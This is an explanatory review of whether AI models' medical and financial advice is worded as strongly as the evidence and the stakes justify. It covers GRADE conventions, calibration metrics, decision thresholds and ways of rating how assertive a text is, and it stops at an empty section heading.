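# Does the strength of an AI recommendation match its uncertainty? Testing advice in medicine and finance

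## What does it mean for a recommendation to match its uncertainty?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give advice when they answer questions about symptoms, medicines, savings and debt. They can recommend the same action more or less strongly. To someone whose blood pressure has run slightly high for a few months, a model might write "you must start medication", "you should start medication" or "you could consider starting medication". "Must" leaves the reader no choice, and someone who takes it at face value will think it dangerous to wait. "Should" makes medication the default, which the reader may still decline for a good reason. "Could consider" leaves the decision open, and the sensible response is to find out more, probably from a doctor, before choosing.

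Medicine has rules for choosing between such wordings. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, gives its rules in a chapter of its manual, *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*. If a committee believes from the evidence that the vast majority of practitioners and patients would choose a treatment, it makes a strong recommendation and writes "offer" or "advise". If benefits and harms are more closely balanced, so that some people would choose the treatment and others would not, it writes "consider". It keeps "must" for legal duties and for cases where ignoring the recommendation would have serious consequences. Other panels use different verbs for the same purpose, such as "clinicians should" and "clinicians can consider" in the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*. People reading a chatbot's answer have no similar guide to what its wording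 means.

Recommendation strength is how firmly a text directs its reader to an action. It matches the uncertainty behind the advice when the recommendation is exactly as firm as the evidence and the consequences of a mistake justify. Some mismatches are harmless. A mismatch is called decision-relevant miscalibration if it would lead the reader to choose a worse action, such as taking unnecessary tablets for years or staying home overnight with a stroke.

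### Evidence, confidence, words and reader

Four things, which can vary independently, affect whether a recommendation matches its uncertainty: how well research supports the advice, how confident the model is, how strong the wording is, and how the reader interprets it.

Guideline panels commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 110 organisations endorse, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. A panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately decides whether its recommendation is strong or weak (many panels write "conditional"). The two ratings usually go together, because a panel that is unsure how much good or harm a treatment does can seldom be sure that the good outweighs the harm. But NICE's manual calls strength "conceptually different" from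 the quality of the evidence, and sometimes a panel should make a strong recommendation despite low certainty. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of avian influenza. The evidence that the antiviral drug oseltamivir helps was indirect, drawn from seasonal flu, and its certainty was low. The World Health Organization still strongly recommended the drug because avian influenza kills so many patients and no effective alternative existed.

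Strong recommendations based on weak evidence are common. Among 202 graded recommendations in eight Irish national guidelines, Chong and colleagues counted 151 strong ones, of which 96 had low or very low certainty evidence or no studies. Of the 51 conditional recommendations, 12 had moderate or high certainty evidence. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where good trials are scarce. Roughly seven in ten of the strong recommendations with low or very low certainty evidence, excluding those with no studies, fitted one of five situations in which GRADE accepts the combination, though the panels had not named those situations in their texts. A strong recommendation based on weak evidence is therefore not automatically an error, and anyone testing a model's advice has to know what else the panel weighed.

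Researchers can also measure a language model's internal confidence, an estimate of its own certainty based on the probabilities it assigns to words, how far its repeated answers agree, or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Users normally see none of this. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) points out that the main sign of certainty available to them is how assertive the language is. The paper tested GPT-4, now several generations old, on political statements that fact-checkers had already rated, and found only a weak relationship between the model's internal certainty and the assertiveness of its language.

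A June 2026 paper, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, describes a similar mismatch in medicine. The researchers could recover the strength of the evidence for a clinical claim from a model's activations, but the models did not give that strength when asked to grade the claim. The signal came largely from how the claims were worded, and other prompts might draw out better grades, so the result doesn't show that the models had a considered view of the evidence and failed to report it.

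A model's internal confidence is also no substitute for certainty of evidence. A model may be almost certain, and right, that a guideline recommends a drug only weakly because the trials were small. It should then state what the guideline says confidently but hedge its advice about taking the drug. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or a piece of advice, such as "possibly" or "may be worth considering". A test that required firm advice whenever the model was confident would mark this answer wrong.

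Whether a recommendation conveys its uncertainty also depends on how readers interpret it. In *Evidence-informed language*, Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,620 physicians and medical students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Given a strong recommendation, 87% said they would treat every eligible patient; given a weak one, fewer than 9% said so. On average, they would treat 88 patients in 100 on the strong recommendation and 46 on the weak one. Answers to the weak recommendation varied much more, with most physicians between 30 and 80, and a quarter of all respondents felt unable to give a figure. These were intentions stated in a survey, but they came from people who work with guidelines or are training to. If they disagree this much about what a weak recommendation means, patients may well interpret "you could consider" in very different ways. *Validation, visibility,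 vagueness and variation*, a review of British veterinary guidelines on antibiotics, describes even "should" as more open to differing interpretations than "must".

### How researchers measure calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. Suppose a model gives ten diagnoses and states 90% confidence in each. If seven turn out right, it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. But a perfectly calibrated model would also get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance, so real tests use hundreds or thousands of answers instead of ten.

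A reliability diagram makes the same comparison across the whole range of confidence. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and plots one point for each bin, with average confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. For a calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal. The ten diagnoses would appear as a point at 90 across and 70 up, below the line. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average size of the gaps, with each bin weighted by how many answers it holds:

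ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. If the same model gave ten more answers at 60% and got six right, that bin would have no gap, and the ECE over all twenty answers would be 10 points. Testoni and Calixto (2025) used ten bins in *Mind the Gap*, which tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical multiple-choice questions.

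A model that gets 70% of its answers right can achieve a perfect ECE of zero by stating 70% every time, which doesn't show which answers to trust. The Brier score is less prone to this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong answer counts as 0, and a lower score is better. For the ten diagnoses at 90%, each of the seven right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the three wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If the model had stated 70% throughout, it would have scored 0.21. It could score better still by giving the seven right answers a higher probability than the other three.

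The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual probability estimate. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. In the example, the overconfident model's extra 0.04 is the square of its 20-point gap (0.2² = 0.04).

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a model can have it without being calibrated. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If seven of ten answers are right, as before, a model that states 70% for all ten has perfect calibration but no discrimination.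 One that states 95% for the seven right answers and 85% for the three wrong ones discriminates perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated because every answer it rated at 85% was wrong.

Testoni and Calixto, who estimated confidence from the agreement among ten repeated answers, also found that a model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, had the highest AUROC, a measure of discrimination, but was among the worst calibrated. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better calibration either. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama-3.1-70B was better calibrated. A hospital that wants to send the least certain answers to a doctor needs discrimination, while a patient who acts on "90%" as a probability needs calibration.

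### Certainty about a fact and direction to act

All these scores apply only to statements that can be true or false, such as "This mole is probably harmless." They can't be applied to an instruction such as "Have it looked at this month." Stated certainty, which is how sure a text sounds about a fact, whether in words or numbers, therefore differs from recommendation strength, and researchers give different instructions for measuring each. *MetaFaith* (2025) used a language model to rate assertiveness from 0 to 1, with "This is certainly the case" as an example of a more assertive statement and "This might be the case" as an example of a less assertive one. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used a judge to separate suggestions, such as "You might want to try", from verdicts and commands. A single sentence can combine high certainty with a weak recommendation, as in "This is certainly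 a mild infection, and you might want to try resting."

An AI's advice can also be dangerously less urgent than its own explanation warrants. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026. Each prompt asked for a short explanation, one of four levels of urgency and a confidence from 0 to 100%. One patient was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes whose blood results met the criteria for ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids that needs emergency care. In 5 of 16 answers to the version with laboratory results, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, even though the published explanations from these answers name ketoacidosis and warn that it can get worse. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the same pattern in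 an asthma case, where the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. The evidence is narrow, since all 33 under-triaged emergencies came from these two scenarios. In all 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department.

Checking whether a model's probabilities are accurate does not test the advice that follows from them. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a lump being harmless, and over many such lumps nine in ten are, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its advice could be "ignore it", "consider having it checked" or "you must have it checked this week", and its calibration score would be the same. Which advice is right depends on how serious the remaining 10% of cases are and how burdensome a check would be. These determine the decision threshold, the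 probability of a problem above which acting is better than not acting. Asking for confidence in the recommendation itself does not solve this, because a model may assign a 90% probability to waiting being the best option without indicating how bad waiting would be in the other cases.

It is also unclear how much such figures reflect whether an answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how well a model's reported confidence predicts whether its answer is correct and whether it later chooses to answer or abstain. In models without a separate reasoning stage, reported confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness for nearly every pairing of model and dataset. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) notes that studies of confidence typically rely on ECE and reliability diagrams, and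 rarely test whether models use their confidence to choose actions when the payoffs change.

### Names for parts of the question

The research has no agreed vocabulary, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) traces several overlapping terms. Ghafouri and colleagues first define "epistemic calibration" as alignment between a model's internal confidence and its language, and later as alignment between its language and its actual correctness. A model that is confident but wrong, and sounds confident, meets the first definition but not the second. "Faithful uncertainty" and "faithful calibration" mean agreement between words and internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) adds a "model-centric" version, which does not require the model to use words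 like "likely" as people understand them. That may be useful for studying models, but it is too lax for advice that a person will read. Under "linguistic calibration", from work by Band and colleagues, the confidence statements in a long text pass if they let readers make calibrated forecasts of their own.

"Certainty inflation" has two uses. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for paraphrases that sound more certain than the original text. For example, the model Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased a radiology report that had offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding, and the paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to recommendations, where it describes advice that gets a guideline's content right but states a weak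 recommendation in firm language.

The existing term "decision risk" is too narrow to cover all of this. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Formalism and Approach for Improving Robustness of Large Language Models*, defined it for multiple-choice tests of commonsense inference, some of which they had made unanswerable, for example by swapping in an unrelated question. A model incurs decision risk if it answers when no option is correct or abstains when one is, regardless of how it words the answer. In a follow-up, *Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models* (2024), they kept the definition and again counted the two mistakes equally, though they acknowledged that one could matter more in some applications.

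## How strong should a recommendation be when mistakes have unequal costs?

Firm advice to go to hospital can be right even when a heart attack is unlikely, because a person who stays at home during a heart attack may die, while one who goes in with indigestion loses only an evening and perhaps some money. The strength of a recommendation therefore can't simply follow the probability of a diagnosis, or of any other outcome.

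### The decision threshold

Confidence in a diagnosis comes in degrees, but the patient must either go to hospital or stay at home. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the decision threshold as the link between confidence and action. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the threshold in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their derivation. It starts from four possible outcomes, since a patient may or may not have the disease and may or may not be treated. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is.

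Let p be the probability of disease. The benefit of acting when needed, B, is how much better off someone with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm of acting needlessly, H, is how much worse off someone without the disease is with treatment than without it. Acting therefore has an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H, and it is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

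which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 50% if B and H are equal, and it falls towards zero as B grows.

Suppose a missed heart attack does 99 times as much harm as an unneeded emergency visit. With H = 1 and B = 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. If the probability of a heart attack is 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 from staying at home and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from going. "Go now" is therefore the right advice even though the patient is probably not having a heart attack, and a good answer can include both points.

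B is usually smaller than the full cost of the disease, because treatment seldom removes all of it. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) repeats an example for colorectal cancer in which a missed cancer has a cost of 100 and a detected one has a cost of 11. A needless investigation has a cost of 1, because it risks bleeding or a perforated colon. B is therefore 100 − 11 = 89, and the threshold is 1/(89 + 1), or about 1.1%.

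The probability and the threshold must also refer to the same event. Imagine a drug that seriously harms 1 in 100 people who take it. Without the drug, 20% of people with a certain disease suffer an equally serious complication, and the drug halves that risk. It prevents 10 complications for every 100 people with the disease, so it is worth taking if the probability of having the disease is above 1/10, or 10%. For someone who certainly has the disease, the drug is worth taking if their risk of the complication is above 0.01/0.5, or 2%. A tester who compared a 5% risk of the complication with the 10% threshold for the disease would wrongly mark down advice to take the drug. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that mix-ups of this kind partly explain why calculated thresholds often look implausible beside the ones doctors use. Another reason is that people often don't choose the action with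 the best average outcome, which is the rule used to calculate the thresholds.

An error in an estimated probability changes the advice only if it puts the case on the wrong side of the threshold. If the threshold for going to hospital is a 1% risk, a model that estimates 5% when the true risk is 30% is badly calibrated, but its advice is the same as it would be with the true risk. A model that estimates 0.5% when the true risk is 3% makes a much smaller error but keeps the patient at home. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a model can support the best decision at a given threshold even if it is miscalibrated elsewhere, as long as it puts cases on the correct side. Net benefit, a score that weights unneeded actions according to the threshold, uses the same idea.

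### When better information could reverse the advice

Now suppose that operating on someone who doesn't need surgery is as bad as failing to operate on someone who does, so the threshold for operating is 50%. If a surgeon's best estimate is a 55% probability that the patient needs the operation, operating has an expected loss of 0.45 and waiting has one of 0.55, so operating is slightly better. But if the plausible range runs from 40% to 70%, it includes the threshold, and one more scan could reverse the advice. That uncertainty justifies saying "you could consider surgery" rather than "you should have surgery." The advice should be weaker than it was for the patient with chest pain, even though this patient is eleven times as likely to need the operation as that patient was to need the emergency department.

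Misjudging how bad each mistake is can also reverse the advice. If a needless operation were 1.25 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for operating would rise to about 56%, and waiting would become the better choice. For the patient with chest pain, at a probability of 5%, staying at home would be better only if an unneeded visit were more than five times as bad as assumed.

These cases suggest that the strength of a recommendation should reflect both how much better the action is than the alternatives and how likely that ranking is to stay the same given better information. Being sure of the ranking isn't enough. A pharmacist may know that one brand of painkiller is slightly cheaper than an identical one, but "you must buy this brand" would be far too strong, because a customer who ignores the advice loses almost nothing. A large expected advantage isn't enough either if it depends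 on one doubtful estimate.

A recommendation can be to gather more information first. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), replaced the single threshold with two for cases where a test is available. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. If a scan is safe and informative, the surgeon could firmly recommend it but recommend the operation only conditionally. Some guideline panels already compare their evidence with thresholds in a similar way. The panel for *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention*, which covers relatives of people with aortic disease, checked whether the 95% confidence intervals around its estimates crossed decision thresholds.

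Uncertainty about a probability can change the direction of the advice as well as its strength. Rothblum and Yona consider a patient with a predicted risk of 4% and a treatment that is worthwhile only above a risk of 5%, because its benefit (B) is 19 times its harm (H). If the prediction is exact, treatment isn't worthwhile. If it may be wrong, they propose choosing the threshold that minimises the worst-case regret, which is the most someone could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight.

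If the 4% prediction could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, the true risk is between 0% and 14%, since it can't be negative. Treating loses at most 1 unit, when the risk is 0%, while withholding treatment loses up to 0.14 × 19 − 0.86 = 1.8 units, when the risk is 14%, so treating is safer. If the error is at most 2 points, the range is 2% to 6%, and withholding is safer, with a worst loss of 0.2 units against 0.6 for treating. Choosing the option with the smaller worst loss is deliberately cautious. Someone who wanted the best average outcome, and who thought 4% was the right average, would not treat in either case. But both ranges include the 5% threshold, so the advice should be conditional whichever rule an adviser uses.

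### Repaying a debt or buying shares

The same calculation works for money. Suppose someone has $1,000 to spare and owes $1,000 on a credit card that charges 22% a year. Repaying the card would save $220 in interest over the year. They could instead buy one company's shares, which, for simplicity, will either gain 40% or lose 20% in that time. If the shares rise, the buyer makes $400, which is $180 more than repaying would have saved. If the shares fall, the buyer loses $200 and misses the $220 saving, ending up $420 worse off than by repaying. Buying is better only if the probability of a gain is above 420/(420 + 180), or 70%.

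If the chance of a gain is 50%, buying the shares leaves the client $120 worse off on average than repaying the card. At 60%, the client is still $60 worse off. An adviser can firmly recommend repaying the card without knowing what the shares will do, because the interest is certain and only an unusually good forecast would make buying the shares the better choice. Most people would also mind losing $420 more than they would enjoy gaining $180, which strengthens the case for repaying. There are exceptions, such as a client who would have no cash left for rent after repaying.

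If the debt were a mortgage at 4% and the alternative were a fund holding hundreds of companies, the ranking would depend on the forecast return, the client's taxes and how soon the client needed the money. Reasonable changes in any of these could reverse it, so a recommendation either way should be conditional.

### How GRADE separates strength from certainty

GRADE uses a similar standard but doesn't require a panel to quantify every harm. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, define the strength of a recommendation as how confident a panel can be that its desirable consequences outweigh the undesirable ones. As in NICE's rules, a strong recommendation is for choices that all or almost all informed people would make, and a conditional one is for choices that a substantial number would reject.

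Folate, a vitamin taken before and during pregnancy, gets a strong recommendation because high-quality evidence shows that it prevents neural tube defects, which are catastrophic, and because it is cheap and has no proven adverse effects. Chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer gets a conditional recommendation because some women decide that a small possible gain in survival doesn't justify the side effects.

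Certainty of evidence describes how close an estimated effect is likely to be to the true one. The *Brazilian Public Health System protocol for the diagnosis, treatment, and clinical monitoring* of stroke explains in its grades that further studies are unlikely to change confidence in a high-certainty estimate but likely to have a major effect on confidence in a low-certainty one. The advice can stay the same even if the estimate changes. For example, folate would still be worth taking if it prevented half as many birth defects as researchers now think.

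In a related article in the same series, Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) list four influences on the strength of a recommendation: the certainty of the evidence, the balance of good and bad effects, what patients value and how much their values differ, and the use of resources. A panel can therefore have good evidence and still make a conditional recommendation. Silva-Jr, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, give differing patient values and doubts about feasibility as possible reasons for doing so.

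Guidelines commonly use "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones. The German *S3 Guideline for the treatment of psoriasis vulgaris, adapted from EuroGuiDerm* (Nast, Altenburg and colleagues, 2026) has a five-step scale: "we recommend", "we suggest", "we cannot make a recommendation for or against", "we suggest against" and "we recommend against". The middle step is useful when the benefits and risks are evenly balanced or there are no data, and it is clearer than "you could consider".

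The strength of a recommendation also affects how clinicians should spend their time. They can concentrate on helping the patient carry out a strong recommendation, but should spend longer finding out what the patient wants when the recommendation is conditional.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Panels using GRADE are supposed to make strong recommendations on weak evidence only rarely. The current guidance, by Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) in *Core GRADE 7*, reserves them for cases where the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues describe the five situations in which weak evidence can be enough:

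| What the panel knows | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The illness threatens the patient's life, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps | For the treatment | Amphotericin for life-threatening blastomycosis, a fungal infection, although it is more toxic than the alternative |
| The benefit is uncertain, but there is good evidence of harm or high cost | Against the intervention | Whole-body scans to screen for cancer, which produce false alarms and can lead to invasive tests |
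| Weak evidence suggests that two treatments work equally well, and good evidence shows that one does less harm | For the less harmful treatment | Antibiotics instead of radiation or stomach surgery for an early stomach lymphoma linked to *Helicobacter pylori* |
| Good evidence shows that two treatments work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one does more harm | Against the possibly more harmful treatment | ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure in pregnancy, when other drugs work as well |
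| The benefit is modest, and weak evidence suggests that the harm could be catastrophic | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

In all these situations, the article explains, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a 2025 help page for guideline-writing software, gives panels the same test. The test works because these decisions are far from the decision threshold. Death is so much worse than the side effects of amphotericin that even a modest chance of saving the patient's life puts the decision well above the threshold, and new trials would have to show almost no benefit to reverse the advice.

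The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* bases most of its recommendations on clinical consensus, and only three on studies, which were of low quality. It still states that clinicians "should not" stop these sedatives abruptly in patients who are likely to be physically dependent, because withdrawal can cause seizures and can be fatal. It uses weaker wording where less is at stake, stating that clinicians "can consider" moving patients to a longer-acting drug for the taper.

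Hormone replacement therapy shows what can go wrong without such a reason. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it substantially reduced the risk of heart disease in women after the menopause, and evidence of equally low quality suggested that it increased the risk of breast cancer. Panels recommended it strongly, or doctors took their recommendations to be strong, and many doctors enthusiastically encouraged patients to take it. Randomised trials later disproved the benefit to the heart, at least for women well past the menopause, and confirmed the cancer risk. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues conclude that a weak recommendation for the therapy, or perhaps even against it, would have been right. The doubts about both effects existed before the trials, so this judgement doesn't depend on hindsight.

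Many panels make strong recommendations on low-quality evidence outside the five situations. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, examined American guidelines on heart disease and cancer. In the heart guidelines, 206 of the 232 strong recommendations with low-quality evidence fitted none of the five situations, as did 82 of 122 in the cancer guidelines. Three of the five situations justify advice against an intervention, but 208 of the 232 heart recommendations were in favour of one.

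These counts overstate how much of the advice was bad. Both organisations use their own grading systems, so the researchers were applying a standard the panels had not adopted. One recommendation they classed as inappropriate was to calculate a patient's individual risk before a heart valve procedure and discuss it with the patient, which few people would regret doing. In the Irish guidelines, Chong and colleagues found that the recommendations they couldn't fit to any situation were largely about local procedures, such as which organisation was responsible for a task. But the counts do show that a "strong" label in a guideline doesn't prove that firm advice is warranted.

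An overall certainty grade can mislead in the other direction, by making a strong recommendation look overconfident when it isn't. Bos, Hellemons and colleagues (2026), in *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, strongly recommend the drug tacrolimus over cyclosporine after a lung transplant, but grade the overall certainty of the evidence as low. The recommendation is meant to prevent chronic failure of the new lung, and the evidence that tacrolimus does this was of moderate certainty. The overall grade was low because the trials gave less certain evidence about survival and loss of the transplant.

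### Whose costs and values?

All of this depends on the sizes of B and H, but those are for the patient or client to decide. No trial can establish how many days of nausea an extra month of life is worth, or how much a retired couple should mind a fall in their savings. If an adviser chooses those numbers without saying so, a firmly worded recommendation may impose the adviser's preferences on the patient or client.

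Good evidence supports the objection. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues describe two panels that used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug that prevents clots. Each panel stated the values behind its recommendation. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes. The panel for disease of the leg arteries and other peripheral vessels recommended aspirin because it put a high value on avoiding large spending for small gains.

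Patients also differ in how much risk they will accept. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues report a study that asked people at risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, how much bleeding they would risk to prevent one. Most would accept a 22% risk of serious bleeding to cut their risk of a stroke by 8%, but a few would accept only a small risk of bleeding. Drug prices relative to wages also vary by country. According to the same article, a year's supply of an expensive drug may cost as much as one nurse's salary in the United States, four in Poland and twenty in China, yet a chatbot may get the same question from all three countries.

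Djulbegovic and colleagues account for such differences by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it compared with the outcome that the treatment prevents. For the imaginary drug with a 10% threshold, a patient who minds its harm three times as much as the outcome it prevents has a threshold of 30%. If the probability of disease is 20%, the drug is right for a patient who minds both equally but wrong for this one, so no single firm recommendation would suit them both.

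But in some cases almost every plausible set of values leads to the same action, so firm advice overrides very few people's preferences. Nearly everyone with a 5% chance of a heart attack would choose to go to hospital, although someone near the end of life who has decided against further hospital treatment might not. GRADE allows for such exceptions by defining a strong recommendation as one that "all or almost all informed people" would follow. Treating every choice as purely personal could also do harm, because a patient who needs an ambulance might be told only that it is an option.

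When a choice depends on the patient's values, the adviser should name them. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues quote an example from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, on achalasia, a disorder that makes swallowing difficult. UpToDate suggests keyhole surgery for most healthy patients, but adds that those who want to avoid surgery and accept a higher chance that treatment will fail can reasonably choose to have the muscle stretched with a balloon. This is more useful than just "consider surgery", which leaves unclear whether the evidence is poor or the choice depends on the patient. The difference matters because more research may resolve uncertainty about the evidence, but only the patient can settle a question of values.

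Someone testing an AI system can specify the person's circumstances and priorities in the question, or check whether the advice would still be right under a range of plausible assumptions about how bad each mistake would be. Some experimenters tell the model the penalty for each mistake and observe whether it becomes more cautious. If the question leaves out something that would change the ranking of the options, the best answer may be to ask for it. For example, before advising a client who is choosing between overpaying a mortgage and investing in a share fund, the model might need to ask when the client will need the money.

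## How can the strength of wording be measured?

To judge whether a chatbot's advice is too strong, a tester has to grade or score its wording first. Researchers do this in four main ways. People can rate the text against written instructions, a program trained on such ratings can predict how people would rate it, a general-purpose language model can judge it, or the tester can use a fixed list of phrases ranked by strength. Most existing tools measure stated certainty, such as the difference between "certainly" and "perhaps", and need changes to measure the difference between "must" and "consider".

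### Coding by people

Ghafouri and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of assertiveness to compare GPT-4's language with its internal certainty. Their written guide defined a scale from 0, for hesitant or non-committal language, to 10, for language that "leaves no room for doubt". Fourteen coders, three of them experts, rated 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit debates, science writing and arguments written by a language model. Each coder's ratings correlated with the average rating at between 0.50 and 0.81, with most near 0.7 (a perfect correlation is 1). Correlation is unaffected when one coder rates every text two points higher than the others do, so the coders may have disagreed more about the level of assertiveness than these figures suggest.

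Other guides replace the numbers with categories. *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media* (2018) uses four grades of health advice: none, implicit ("Drinking wine is harmful because it causes cancer"), explicit but not addressed to the public (for example, addressed to a government), and explicit and addressed to the public. A document gets the grade of its strongest statement. But these grades measure how direct the advice is, so "you must stop drinking" and "you could consider drinking less" would both get the top grade.

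The strength of a recommendation is easiest to classify when its writers followed a house style, which chatbots don't have. *Flying blind?*, a 2025 review of guidelines on chronic diseases, classified all but one of 163 German and English recommendations by strength. The exception was worded ambiguously. Coders still need to know which convention the writers followed, because "should" is the strongest of the three German grades but the middle one of the three English grades, below "must".

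### Trained scorers

Human coding is slow, so Ghafouri and colleagues trained several models to predict the ratings. The best of their original scorers, a version of GPT-4o, had less than half the error of earlier tools on new texts from the five sources it was trained on. When they trained it on four sources and tested it on the fifth, its error averaged 1.08 on a standardised scale, where giving every text the average rating would produce an error of about 1. A scorer with an error that large may still rank texts usefully, but its individual scores are unreliable. The GPT-4o scorer's error was highest, at 1.42, on arguments written by a language model, which are probably the closest of the five sources to a chatbot's answer. A scorer based on Llama 3.2 11B, which the researchers added in March 2025, averaged 0.87.

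They also checked the GPT-4o scorer against 1,868 ratings from 467 people in the United States, who rated explanations of why political statements were true or false. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and GPT-4o rewrote each one in a less assertive and a more assertive version. The scorer's correlation with people's ratings was 0.59 across all versions but only 0.05 among the less assertive ones, so it could tell hedged text from confident text but could not rank hedged texts. This is a serious weakness for testing advice, which often requires distinguishing between hedged phrases such as "probably worth doing" and "may be worth considering".

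Random errors in a scorer make any relationship look weaker than it is, which raises doubt about the study's main finding that GPT-4's assertiveness hardly followed its internal certainty. But these errors can't be the whole explanation, because people's own ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of only 0.15 with that certainty.

Assertiveness scores can also be misleading for firm statements of ignorance. "There is absolutely no way to know" is assertive, but it expresses no confidence in either answer. Ghafouri and colleagues separated such cases from verdicts and found that the explanations were still too assertive.

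Li, Wang and Yu (2021), in *Detecting Health Advice in Medical Research Literature*, trained a classifier using 6,000 sentences from research abstracts, which people had labelled as strong advice, weak advice or no advice. The classifier reproduced the labels with an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It would need testing again on chatbot answers, however, because researchers word advice fairly uniformly and seldom give orders such as "go to hospital now".

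### Language models as judges

A language model can rate the strength of wording without special training. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) used Google's Gemini Ultra to score decisiveness, which they define as the probability a reader would give to a claim based only on the answer's wording. For example, "He was born in 1961" is more decisive than "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Gemini Ultra's scores for common hedges generally agreed with the probabilities people had assigned to them in a survey.

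Liu and Cohan's *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* repeats this check with a later judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,760 sentences containing 16 hedges. The judge gave "likely" an average score of 0.71, close to the median of 0.70 from people. The largest gap was for "probably not", which the judge scored at 0.33 and people scored at 0.25. On the 800 longer texts that Ghafouri and colleagues had collected, the same judge's correlation with human ratings was only 0.68, though this was the highest of the eight models tried. GPT-5, a newer model, reached 0.55. A judge that scores single hedges accurately may therefore be much less accurate on a whole answer.

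Judges make a different kind of mistake with advice, because they rely on keywords. *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification* (2023) lists sentences that a model labelled as strong advice because they contained "should", although humans had labelled them as no advice. A model also made the opposite mistake, labelling a sentence that "emphasizes the need to consider" a disease as weak advice when the human label was strong. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found a similar bias in judgements about obligation, and replacing "must" with a weaker word such as "suggest" was not enough to correct it. Newer judges may do better, but a tester should try them on sentences such as "the swelling should go down by Friday", which contains "should" but no advice.

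### Fixed lists of phrases

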